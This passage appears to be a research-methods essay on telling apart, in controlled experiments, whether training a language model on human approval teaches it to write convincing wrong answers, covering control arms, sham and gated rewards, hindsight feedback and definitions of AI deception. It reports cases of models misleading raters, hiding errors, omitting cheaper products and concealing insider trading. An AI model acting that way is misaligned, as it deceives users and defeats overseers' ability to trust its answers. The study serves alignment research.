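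The rewriter can also change how convincing an error is. Rewriting a clumsy mistake fluently may fool more people, while spelling out a skipped step may expose the error. Checking that the final answer is unchanged catches only the most obvious failures, so someone has to compare a sample of rewrites with the originals to see whether the error is still there and as easy to notice.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested a related approach, in which one model solves the problem and another writes the explanation. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness, then a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller model could check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so accuracy was 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.0 for the solver alone. A single model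 trained to be both correct and checkable reached only 22.3 per cent, although Kim and Lee say this may partly be because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

The translations were not tested on people. The translator is also a poor choice for an approval study because part of its reward came from convincing the small checker, so putting both arms' answers through it would add trained persuasion. An explainer that has never been trained on anyone's approval would be safer.

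### Hiding the explanation

Researchers could also show raters only the final answer. This removes every difference in explanation, but it may leave nothing to compare. Wen and colleagues' reading questions had two options, so if both arms get a question wrong, they have picked the same option. Raters would then see identical answers, and the gap on shared questions would be zero whatever the arms had learned. This approach doesn't apply to programming, where there is no separate explanation to hide.

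Ratings of the option alone are still useful as a baseline. Suppose raters who see only the option approve 35 per cent of wrong options, while raters who also see the arguments approve 60 per cent of the approval arm's wrong options and 42 per cent of the correctness arm's. The approval arm's arguments then add 25 points and the correctness arm's add 7. If the correctness arm's figure were 20 per cent, its arguments would be lowering approval of wrong options, which would account for part of the gap between the arms.

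### Equal length and statistical adjustment

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, and judges respond to it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that grade medical answers, compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can contain more useful information.

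A shared length limit in training may push one arm towards dense text, so researchers more often adjust the results for length afterwards. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) did this with human ratings. Its two policies trained by reinforcement learning wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for a policy without that training. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that used the ratio of two summaries' lengths to predict which one a person would prefer, then calculated the expected preference for summaries of equal length. They call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference.

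*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a fuller regression for an automatic judge, with terms for the model, the length of the answer and the question. An equivalent for an approval study is

log-odds of approval = question + a × arm + b × log(length)

where a is the difference between the arms for wrong answers of the same length. The experimenter could add a term for how confident the answer sounds, as scored by someone who doesn't know whether it is right. Adjustment doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which compared ways of controlling length during training, the leading length-control method stayed ahead of its competitors after a similar correction.

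The regression needs the two arms' answers to overlap in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average, and warns that the length-controlled score may then be inaccurate. If nearly all of one arm's answers are longer than the other's, the regression has to extrapolate how raters would judge answers at lengths that one arm never produced. The suggested fix is to prompt the models for shorter or longer answers until their lengths overlap.

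### Total and direct effects

If the approval arm fools raters by writing persuasively, all these remedies also remove the exploitation the study is meant to detect, because they remove the difference in style.

Statisticians distinguish the total effect of a treatment from its direct effect. Here the total effect is how much the choice of reward changes the rate at which raters approve wrong answers. The direct effect is how much it would change that rate if both arms wrote in the same style. An invented example, using length to represent style, shows how much the two effects can differ. Each model gives 100 wrong answers.

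| | Long answers | Raters approve, if long | Raters approve, if short | Rater false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Approval arm | 80 | 65% | 35% | 59% |
| Correctness arm | 20 | 60% | 30% | 36% |

The total effect is 59 − 36, or 23 points. The direct effect is 5 points, because at either length raters approve the approval arm's wrong answers at a rate 5 points higher than the control arm's. The other 18 points come from the approval arm's greater share of long answers.

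The total effect shows whether training on approval instead of correctness leads people to accept more wrong answers, which is what a developer wants to know. The direct effect shows only whether the approval arm has learned anything misleading besides writing at length. An experimenter who reported only the 5 points would miss a policy that had learned to hide errors in long answers. The total effect should therefore be the main result, with the direct effect reported beside it as evidence of how the approval arm gets its errors approved.

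The total effect also includes a 9-point fall in the correctness arm's false positive rate, so the approval arm's 14-point rise from the starting model is again the better estimate of exploitation. Longer answers account for 9 of those 14 points, and the other 5 come from answers of the same length. General effects of training are unlikely to explain the longer answers, since the correctness arm's answers became shorter.

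Adjustment can also give misleading results if hard questions lead to both longer answers and subtler errors, which is another reason to compare the arms on the same questions.

Whether to count the 9 points from longer answers as exploitation depends on whether the proxy rewarded length. The experimenter can test this by writing a short and a long version of each wrong answer, with the same error in both, and having the proxy and the raters score them. If the proxy and the raters both score the long versions higher, length is a weakness they share, and the 9 points belong in the estimate. If only the raters do, the approval arm probably became long-winded for some other reason, and the case for calling those points exploitation is much weaker.

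## Extra arms that separate the remaining explanations

A gap between the approval arm and the correctness arm shows that the choice of reward affected how many wrong answers people approve, but not which feature of the reward caused the difference. The approval arm may have learned to fool raters, picked up a persuasive manner on its right answers, or learned from raters who had too little time or information. A small gap may mean only that the study couldn't have detected a larger one. Each explanation predicts how a copy of the model trained on a different reward would behave, so the experimenter can test it by training that copy.

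An extra arm differs from the other two only in its reward, and the same raters evaluate it. At the sample size suggested earlier, rating one more arm takes programmers about 57 hours, in addition to the training runs.

### A sham reward

Some of the rise in approved errors might come from reinforcement learning itself, whatever the reward. A sham arm, whose reward is unrelated to answer quality, measures this part. A convenient way to build one is to shuffle the proxy's scores among a group of answers to the same prompt. The sham arm then gets the same spread of rewards as the approval arm and, like that arm, an update from almost every prompt.

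If raters approve the sham arm's wrong answers as often as the approval arm's, the rise in approval of wrong answers doesn't depend on rewarding approval, which counts against exploitation. If the sham arm's rate stays near the starting model's, general effects of training become a less likely explanation. The strength of that evidence depends on the sham arm's KL distance from the starting model. Shuffled rewards push the policy in no consistent direction, so the sham arm may hardly move, and it would then be weak evidence about the effects of a larger change.

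Random rewards can still have large effects. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points on a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Researchers disagree about the reason. Some attribute it to clipping, which limits how far one PPO or GRPO update can change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes this interpretation, in which tokens that are already likely have more room to gain, so even random updates could strengthen the model's existing habits. Others think the problems were in Qwen's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60 per cent of each problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 per cent of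 cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues also saw them on synthetic problems. The prompt matters too. When they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on unseen problems in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy in every run stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. A sham arm therefore needs exactly the same prompts as the other arms, several random seeds, and test questions written after the model's training data was collected.

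Another possible arm rewards length, which moves the policy in a definite direction. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models with either a learned reward model or a score for coming close to a target length. Language models standing in for human annotators then chose between each trained model's answers and the starting model's.

| Share of comparisons won against the starting model | Learned reward | Length-only reward |
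|---|---|---|
| Long-form question answering | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 63% | 64% |

A reward that ignored content thus reproduced the approval gain. But length isn't a true sham, because raters may trust long answers. If a length-only arm matched the approval arm's rater false positive rate, that would suggest that the approval arm misleads raters through length, not that the approval reward is harmless. Training on length also changed other features of the answers. For question answering, the length-trained model won 56 per cent of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent, with an average of 141 tokens.

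### Approval paid only for correct answers

An approval reward shapes how a model writes its right answers as well as its wrong ones. A clear, confident manner learned on right answers may carry over to wrong ones and make them more convincing, even if the reward never favoured a convincing error. A gated arm tests for this by paying approval only when the answer is correct:

reward = proxy score if the answer is correct, or a fixed low value if it is wrong

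The reward for right answers still depends on approval, so training favours readable explanations. Wrong answers all get the same reward, as in the correctness arm, so the policy isn't rewarded for making them convincing.

The gap between the two basic arms then splits exactly, by the same arithmetic as the split of true minus random:

approval − correctness = (approval − gated) + (gated − correctness)

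Suppose raters approve 60 per cent of the approval arm's wrong answers, 50 per cent of the gated arm's and 42 per cent of the correctness arm's. Of the 18-point gap between the approval and correctness arms, 10 points depend on rewarding wrong answers, which is evidence for exploitation. The other 8 come from habits learned on right answers. Whether these also count as exploitation depends on the habit, since unearned confidence exploits a weakness in raters but a clear layout doesn't. Either way, a developer couldn't remove them by refusing to reward wrong answers. If raters approved the gated arm's errors as often as the approval arm's, rewarding wrong answers would have added nothing to the gap. The comparison should use only questions that every arm gets wrong, because the gated arm will usually be more accurate than the approval arm.

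Kirchner and colleagues used a gated reward to train models to write solutions that are easy to check. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. A prompt gave the prover one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that were incorrect and convincing. Under the gated reward, a solution received the verifier's score if its correctness matched the role and −2 otherwise, which in practice was lower than any score the verifier gave.

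The gated reward trained poorly. Throughout training, solutions from the two roles differed so much in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. They never showed these solutions to people. An approval study has only one role and a fixed proxy, so this problem shouldn't arise there.

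Their preferred reward worked better but would make a poor control, because it rewards mildly convincing errors more than clumsy ones. It compares each solution's score with the average for its group and gives −1 to everything below average. In the helpful role, a wrong solution that scores above average gets minus the amount by which it exceeds the average. One that is 0.3 above average therefore gets −0.3, which is higher than the −1 for a clumsy wrong solution.

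The human results with this reward are still encouraging for the gated approach. Over successive rounds of training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. Approval that depends on correctness can therefore preserve legibility, which training on correctness alone reduced in the same study.

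### Raters with more time or information

The approval arm may be exploiting raters' short time limits and missing information. To test this, the experimenter trains another arm on approval from raters who have an hour instead of three minutes, or who can consult the full passage, a search engine or a complete set of tests. The reward is still approval, but these raters are harder to fool. The final ratings in every arm must come from ordinary raters under the usual limits, so that only the training differs between arms.

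If ordinary raters approve far fewer of this arm's wrong answers than of the approval arm's, the approval arm was probably exploiting its raters' limited time and information. If the two rates are similar, the experimenter should show both arms' wrong answers to the better-informed raters. If those raters are also fooled, the weakness doesn't come from a lack of time or information. Chandna and colleagues ran something close to this arm when they gave their reward model the missing story. Accuracy rose sharply, but there were no human ratings, so the effect on how many wrong answers raters approve is unknown.

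Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used an early relative of this design in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They compared the standard preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Anthropic's Claude 2 with a "non-sycophantic" version, which they made by putting a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the model scored it. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from an earlier model, then took each version's top-scoring answer from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Both versions chose from the same answers, so only the scoring differed.

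The standard version consistently picked more sycophantic answers. Yet selecting answers with it reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy below the level of a single random answer. Two rewards can therefore lead to different amounts of a behaviour even when neither makes it worse than in the starting model, which is another reason to rate that model.

Sharma and colleagues also tested an oracle that always preferred a truthful answer. They prompted a model to agree convincingly with common misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each, and had the standard preference model, a non-sycophantic version of it and the oracle each choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the standard model chose a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. The oracle did so about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. Averaged over all the misconceptions,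 the non-sycophantic version did somewhat better than the standard model but much worse than the oracle.

This experiment compared instructions to one preference model, not two groups of raters, and a language model judged which answers were sycophantic. The method can still serve as a cheap pilot. Before paying for a training run, an experimenter can apply any candidate reward to groups of the starting model's answers, pick the highest-scoring answer in each group, and show the incorrect picks to a few raters.

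Later work on sycophancy has mostly focused on its causes. Shapira and colleagues formally explained how a biased reward amplifies it, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends similar reasoning to bias from shifts in the raters' state. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. They measured three kinds of sycophancy at each training stage in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After the models had learned from example replies, but before any preference training, sycophancy was already at least 92 per cent of its level after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

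Their results also show that a correctness reward may not be neutral. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the final stage, which rewarded verifiable correctness. In Tülu 3, the corresponding stage added only 1.5 points. A sham arm would show whether such a rise comes from the correctness reward or from further training of any kind.

Yang and colleagues compared successive stages of single training runs. Each stage started from the model the previous one produced, and they didn't train a copy of that model through the same stage with a different reward. Much of the example data also came from stronger models that had already had preference training. The study is good evidence that sycophancy can appear early, but we can't tell from it what training on approval would have added to a given starting model.

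### Approval given after the outcome is known

More time doesn't help raters much if the fault only shows up later, such as when a program receives unusual data or a customer opens the wrong product. Another arm is therefore trained on approval that raters give after learning how things turned out. If ordinary raters, who don't know the outcome, approve far fewer of this arm's wrong answers than of the approval arm's, the approval arm was probably exploiting raters' false hopes, which seeing the outcome would have corrected. If the rates are similar, the outcome doesn't reveal the errors that fool people.

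For tasks with an answer key, telling raters the answer would make this arm nearly the same as the gated or correctness arm, since few people would knowingly approve a wrong answer. The design is most useful for tasks where the outcome is only partial evidence of quality.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students. In the shopping task, the chatbot is given the features of three products. The customer needs one particular feature but doesn't know which products have it. True utility is −1 if the customer buys a product without that feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

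A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and judged the conversations. In the immediate arm, it gave feedback at the end of the conversation. In the partial-hindsight arm, it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and in the oracle-hindsight arm it had full information about the outcome. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, satisfaction ratings in the immediate arm rose while true utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, true utility rose to 0.18. With oracle hindsight, both ratings and utility improved.

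They then recruited 200 people, who each used one of two versions of Llama-3-8B in one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the version trained with partial hindsight.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
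| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two models got almost the same approval at the end of the conversation, although one led people to much worse purchases. With about 100 people per model, the 0.05-point difference in satisfaction has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way, so the ratings may not be exactly equal. But any difference is small compared with the 1.09-point drop in satisfaction with the immediate-feedback model once people learned what they had bought.

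The two models would have looked equally good to an experimenter who measured only approval. But the partial-hindsight model had earned its ratings largely with accurate advice, while the immediate-feedback model had earned them with claims that turned out to be false. Satisfaction after the conversation correlated with true utility for the partial-hindsight model but not significantly for the immediate-feedback model, so people could no longer tell good advice from bad when it came from the model trained on immediate approval. The d′ statistic measures this kind of loss of discrimination.

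The result supports exploitation because the two models differed only in when the feedback came. The main gap is that people didn't rate the starting model or a correctness-trained arm, so the human study alone can't show whether immediate feedback made the advice worse or hindsight feedback made it better. In the simulation, immediate feedback did make it worse. Another limitation is that the raters who trained the models were simulated. Their preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, but with so few scenarios the true match rate could plausibly be as low as about 70 per cent.

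Partial hindsight also left a loophole. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, but the partial-hindsight model mentioned only a suitable machine at $950 and left out another at $770. A customer who learns only that the purchase has the right racks will still be satisfied, so the feedback doesn't penalise the omission. Oracle hindsight should close this loophole, but Liang and colleagues tested that arm only in simulation.

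### A positive control

When raters approve the approval arm's wrong answers no more often than the correctness arm's, there may have been no exploitation, or the study may have been unable to detect it. A positive control can tell these apart. It is a copy of the model trained to write convincing wrong answers, with the gated reward turned round:

reward = proxy score if the answer is wrong, or a fixed low value if it is correct

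Suppose raters approve 40 per cent of the starting model's wrong answers, 70 per cent of the positive control's and 43 per cent of the approval arm's. The study can evidently detect convincing errors, and approval training produced at most a tenth of the effect of deliberate training to produce them, which counts against exploitation. If the positive control's rate were also about 40 per cent, a null result for the approval arm would be very weak evidence against exploitation. Because the positive control learns to answer almost everything wrongly, even easy questions, its rate, like the others, should be calculated only on questions that every arm answers wrongly.

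A high rate for the positive control shows only that the model can write errors that fool people when training rewards them. It isn't evidence of exploitation in the approval arm.

The sneaky role in Kirchner and colleagues' study is the closest published example. Its solutions went from obvious blunders to subtle flaws, such as one wrong step in translating a word problem into an equation. Contractors still caught most of them, but their accuracy fell from round to round. The same pilot included an arm that, like an approval arm, earned reward for convincing the verifier regardless of correctness. Contractors' accuracy on its solutions didn't change significantly between rounds.

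Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this pilot was flawed. Only ten contractors took part, and they had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice would have made them better at spotting errors in later rounds, which would have hidden part of the decline in their accuracy, while fatigue could have caused a decline by itself. The main study, with 75 contractors, put the different models' solutions in random order but didn't include sneaky ones. The evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is therefore only suggestive.

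The positive control should be a separate model. Their helpful prover lost accuracy at the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. Training may also fail to find convincing errors. After one round of verifier training, none of their separately trained sneaky models could exploit a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. Comparing the proxy's scores for the control's wrong answers with its scores for right answers will reveal such a failure before any rater sees the answers.

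Raters who see many well-hidden errors may become suspicious of every answer, so the positive control should supply only a small share of what each rater judges.

### Which arm to add

The table shows which explanations each arm can test.

| Arm | Any training raises the rate | Persuasive writing carries over from right answers | Raters lacked time or information | The study couldn't detect exploitation |
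|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness arm | Partly | No | No | No |
| Sham reward | Yes | No | No | No |
| Approval only if correct | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Better-informed raters | No | No | Yes | No |
| Approval after the outcome | No | No | Yes, if the outcome reveals the error | No |
| Positive control | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these arms removes the effect of greater ability, which still requires comparing the models on shared questions and at several checkpoints.

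If the budget allows only one extra arm, the gated arm is usually the best choice. The experimenter already has the proxy and the verifier, so this arm needs no new approval data, whereas the two arms that change what the training raters know do. Its training also rewards arguing well, which the correctness arm's does not, so a gap between the gated and approval arms is much harder to attribute to poor writing in the control.

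The positive control is the better choice if a pilot suggests that the gap will be close to zero, because the experimenter then has to show that the study could have detected a gap. If the proxy lacks information that the raters have, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the experimenter should repair the proxy before adding any extra arm.

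## What a difference between the arms says about deception

Suppose raters approve far more of the approval arm's wrong answers than of the correctness arm's, and the extra arms have ruled out the more ordinary explanations. Many people would then say the model has learned to deceive. They could mean that the approval reward caused raters to approve more wrong answers, that the policy's answers have features that fool people in general, or that the policy knowingly misleads raters. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the control arm provides only some of it.

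| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the correctness arm supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The approval reward caused raters to approve more wrong answers | A higher rater false positive rate than in an arm that differs only in its reward | The comparison itself |
| The answers have features that fool people in general | A rate that stays high with raters who had no part in the training signal | A baseline for how often the same raters approve other errors |
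| The policy misleads raters knowingly | Signs that the right answer was available to it, and that its answers depend on what the rater can check | Nothing directly |

The correctness arm can't show whether a policy knows the right answer, because the experimenter varied only the reward. A policy that has worked out the right answer and hides it will raise the rater false positive rate, and so will one that doesn't know the right answer but learned a persuasive manner in training. The gap between the arms could be 18 points in either case.

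The other two claims can also come apart, since a policy may learn to fool only the people whose verdicts shaped its reward.

### Selection with no aim at raters

Approved errors can accumulate even if nothing in the process targets raters. Suppose a model produces 100 candidate answers, 40 of them right. One rater checks each answer, and raters approve 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The developer keeps only the approved answers.

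| | Candidates | Kept after approval | Approved again by fresh raters, if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 36 | 32.4 |
| Wrong | 60 | 18 | 5.4 |
| All | 100 | 54 | 37.8 |

A rater approved every one of the kept answers, and a third of them are wrong. An experimenter who reused those verdicts would report a rater false positive rate of 100 per cent, even though the model wrote all 100 answers before any rater saw them and hasn't changed since.

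Testing the 18 approved wrong answers on new raters, who took no part in the selection, shows what the selection picked up. If the first raters approved them through random lapses of attention, these answers are no more convincing than the 42 they rejected, and new raters will approve about 30 per cent of the 18. If new raters approve many more than that, the 18 answers have something in common that fools people.

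The result can also fall in between. Suppose that half of the wrong answers each have a 50 per cent chance of fooling a rater, and the other half a 10 per cent chance. The average is still 30 per cent. The first raters approve 15 of the convincing errors and 3 of the clumsy ones, and fresh raters then approve about 43 per cent of those 18. In general,

fresh raters' rate = average chance + variance of the chances ÷ average chance

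which here is 0.3 + 0.04 ÷ 0.3. Keeping only the answers that two raters approved would raise the fresh raters' rate to about 48 per cent. These errors really do fool people more often than the model's usual ones, yet nothing in the example represents a rater or wants anything from one.

Training goes further than this example because it also makes the model produce more answers like the approved ones. The model learns nothing from random lapses about how to fool the next rater, so only the features that the approved errors share carry over to new answers. Shapira and colleagues use an ideal-case formula with no term for the policy's information about raters, and they conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it.

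The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues works as a test with fresh raters. The judgments behind the task-specific proxy came from an earlier study whose evaluators had no time limit, and those behind the general proxy came from Chatbot Arena users, so the 35 readers probably contributed to neither. Their false positive rate still rose by about 24 points in both settings, which is hard to attribute to the quirks of a few people. The 10 programmers are a weaker test because the two-test rule may have come partly from their own habits. Wen and colleagues say they didn't study evaluators of differing ability, so "people in general" here means people with roughly that skill and that much time.

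### Two definitions that leave knowledge out

The paper by Lang and colleagues, whose example was an assistant that hides error messages, gives a formal definition of deceptive inflation. Two things must be higher for the policy than for a reference policy:

- the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its performance, counting underestimates as zero
- its average performance as the evaluator judges it

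The evaluator's judgement depends on what they observe and believe. An evaluator who always judged performance correctly would never overestimate it, so no policy could meet the definition.

In an approval study, the evaluator's judgement of performance is approval. An approved wrong answer counts as an overestimate of one and every other answer as zero, so the average overestimate is the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved. In the earlier example of three models, of every 100 answers, raters approved 20 wrong ones from the starting model and 30 from the approval arm, while total approval rose from 55 to 67.5 per cent. The approval arm therefore meets the definition relative to the starting model, but the correctness arm doesn't, since raters approved only about 15 of its wrong answers.

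The definition of deceptive inflation counts approved errors, not how convincing each error is. If a policy's accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent and its rater false positive rate from 40 to 60 per cent, the share of answers that are wrong but approved falls from 20 to 18 per cent. That isn't deceptive inflation, even though the average error has become more convincing. A study can therefore find exploitation without finding deceptive inflation.

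The choice of reference policy matters too. Lang and colleagues use the best possible policy under the true reward. They prove that if RLHF's ideal policy differs from it, the RLHF policy shows deceptive inflation, wastes effort on proving its good work to the evaluator, or both. Nobody has the best possible policy in practice, and a correctness arm is the nearest thing an experimenter can train. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, a co-author, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the team had considered letting researchers plug in any reference policy. They decided against it because the choice can change what the definition means, which would give researchers too much freedom.

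Wen and colleagues call their finding "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended by the developers". The label requires that the developers used innocuous rewards, training data and prompts, and that the resulting model misleads human evaluators. "Unintended" therefore refers only to the developers' intentions and leaves open what the model intended or knew.

### A policy that could not have known

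Suppose a policy sees only the opening of a story, guesses between two answers and writes a fluent argument for its guess. Wen and colleagues' reading policies were in this position on most of their training questions because story text was missing. Suppose also that, after training, raters approve more of the policy's wrong guesses and more of its answers overall.

This policy meets both conditions for deceptive inflation, since neither depends on what the policy saw. But it falls outside the theory behind the definition, which assumes that the policy sees everything and the evaluator only part. In the reading task, the policy didn't have the whole passage, while the rater had all of it but was short of time. Emmons told Filan that limits on human reasoning were part of the motivation for modelling evaluators as seeing only part of the world, but that the paper contains nothing precise about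 them. The definition can still describe the guessing policy, but the proof that RLHF leads to such policies doesn't cover it.

The "U-Sophistry" label can also fit the guessing policy. The only reason it might not is the developers' conduct, since their critics doubt that training on cut-off stories counts as an innocuous practice. Both terms would apply equally to a policy that had read the whole story, had the right answer available and argued for the wrong one.

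The guessing policy can't know which option is right, but it may still represent that the quotation it is inventing appears nowhere in its input. Chandna and colleagues describe such a policy as learning to "hide the fact that it doesn't have enough information". Their experiments don't show whether anything in the model represents that lack, so the phrase describes the effect on readers. An experimenter who wants to know whether a policy misleads knowingly has to check separately what it knows about the answer and what it knows about the evidence it offers.

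### Does deception require knowledge?

Emmons makes the strongest case that deception doesn't require intent. He told Filan that the team deliberately sought a definition "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes", under which an agent can learn deception by trial and error. Filan pointed out that whether a policy counts as deceptive then depends partly on how badly the human forms beliefs. Emmons illustrated this worry with a robot that only opens a fridge door, after which its confused owner concludes that it has cleaned the house. He said that training might not select for door-opening. But if the owner's mistake earned the robot a thumbs-up, training would reinforce the behaviour, and the definition is meant to capture that kind of deception. On this view, whether the behaviour is deceptive or accidental depends on whether training reinforced it because it misled the human.

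*AI Deception* (2025) traces functionalist definitions of deception to research on animal signalling, where a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to act on a false assumption in a way that benefits the signaller. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a functionalist definition because researchers still don't know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

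The functional view suits a control-arm study well because comparing the arms provides the evidence needed to apply it. If convincing errors are common in the approval arm and not in the correctness arm, they are there because training for approval rewarded them. The view also has practical support from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), which covers both intentional and unintentional deception and reports that further training significantly reduced deception.

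On the other side, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard view in philosophy that to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, so misleading someone by accident isn't deception. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute add a scientific objection. They compare work on AI scheming with the 1970s studies that credited apes with language, and argue that researchers in both fields read intentions into behaviour that has simpler explanations. One study of chess-playing models counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a bad move would look the same. False statements may likewise be inadvertent errors. Summerfield and colleagues also doubt that a model can "pretend", since pretending means keeping one's own beliefs alongside the adopted ones, and a model can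 take on many roles without having one identity of its own.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) defines deceit as misrepresenting information that the system has, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. A system that flipped one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, but the denial would not be chosen for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov argues that broad definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

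The coin example doesn't quite answer Emmons, because nobody trained the coins. If the system were trained on rewards from raters who disliked confessions, the second coin would come to favour denial because of how denials affected the raters. Emmons would call the trained coin's denials deceptive because training selected them for that effect. Shkolnikov would still want evidence that the effect on the listener influences the system when it answers.

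A test of intent from Ward and colleagues distinguishes the two arms. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy. To check, we can ask whether another policy would have been just as good if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In the approval-trained arm, if raters were certain to approve everything, a persuasive error would earn no more reward than a clumsy one, so training would not favour it. Approval is therefore the reason for the persuasion, provided we count the training process as the agent that chose the policy. In the correctness-trained arm, fooling a rater earns no reward, so the model's convincing errors are accidental.

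For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the functional sense of deception is enough, because users will believe the same wrong answers either way. What the model knows matters more for predicting what will happen when conditions change. A fixed persuasive habit will work less well on a rater with more time, whereas a policy that takes account of the rater could adapt. Anyone who reports a gap between the arms as "deception" should therefore define the word, since many readers will assume the philosophers' definition.

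### Evidence about what the policy knew

The clearest evidence that a model knows the right answer is that it gives that answer when asked in another way. The experimenter can ask the questions that the approval arm got wrong again in a new conversation, without requesting an argument or with the options in reverse order. Reversing the order exposes a policy that always gives the same letter. Repeating each question also helps rule out lucky guesses, because ten independent guesses between two options include nine or more right answers only about 1 per cent of the time.

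*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives another reason to use many phrasings. It counts a system as having a belief to the extent that the belief predicts its behaviour, and notes that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, so a right answer to one rewording predicts very little about how the model will behave in other contexts.

Shkolnikov objects that a later answer doesn't reveal what the model held earlier, because the new question changes the model's internal state. In one experiment, two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, had to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Asked later which one they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt had already stated the secret choice, they put about 99.9 per cent of the probability on it. The objection is weaker for a question with a fixed answer,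 because a model that is reliably right must be able to get the answer from somewhere. But an easier wording may let the model work out something it hadn't worked out the first time.

It also helps to look at the probabilities the policy gave each answer before sampling. Shkolnikov found that sampling sometimes produced a false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher probability. Such a sample is poor evidence that the model favoured the false answer.

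A stronger test changes what the listener knows. Shkolnikov had the models play a trading agent that had used a tip about a merger, and varied whether the manager reading its report already knew about the tip. When the manager didn't know, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

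An approval study could use this design by telling the policy either that the rater has the answer key or that the rater has three minutes and no key. If the approval arm argues for wrong answers less often when told the rater has the key, its answers depend on what it is told the rater knows. Running the same test on the correctness arm would show how much of that dependence came from the approval reward, since both arms share what the starting model learned from its original training data. Finding no difference between the two descriptions would be weaker evidence, because the approval arm's training may not have taught it to respond to descriptions of raters.
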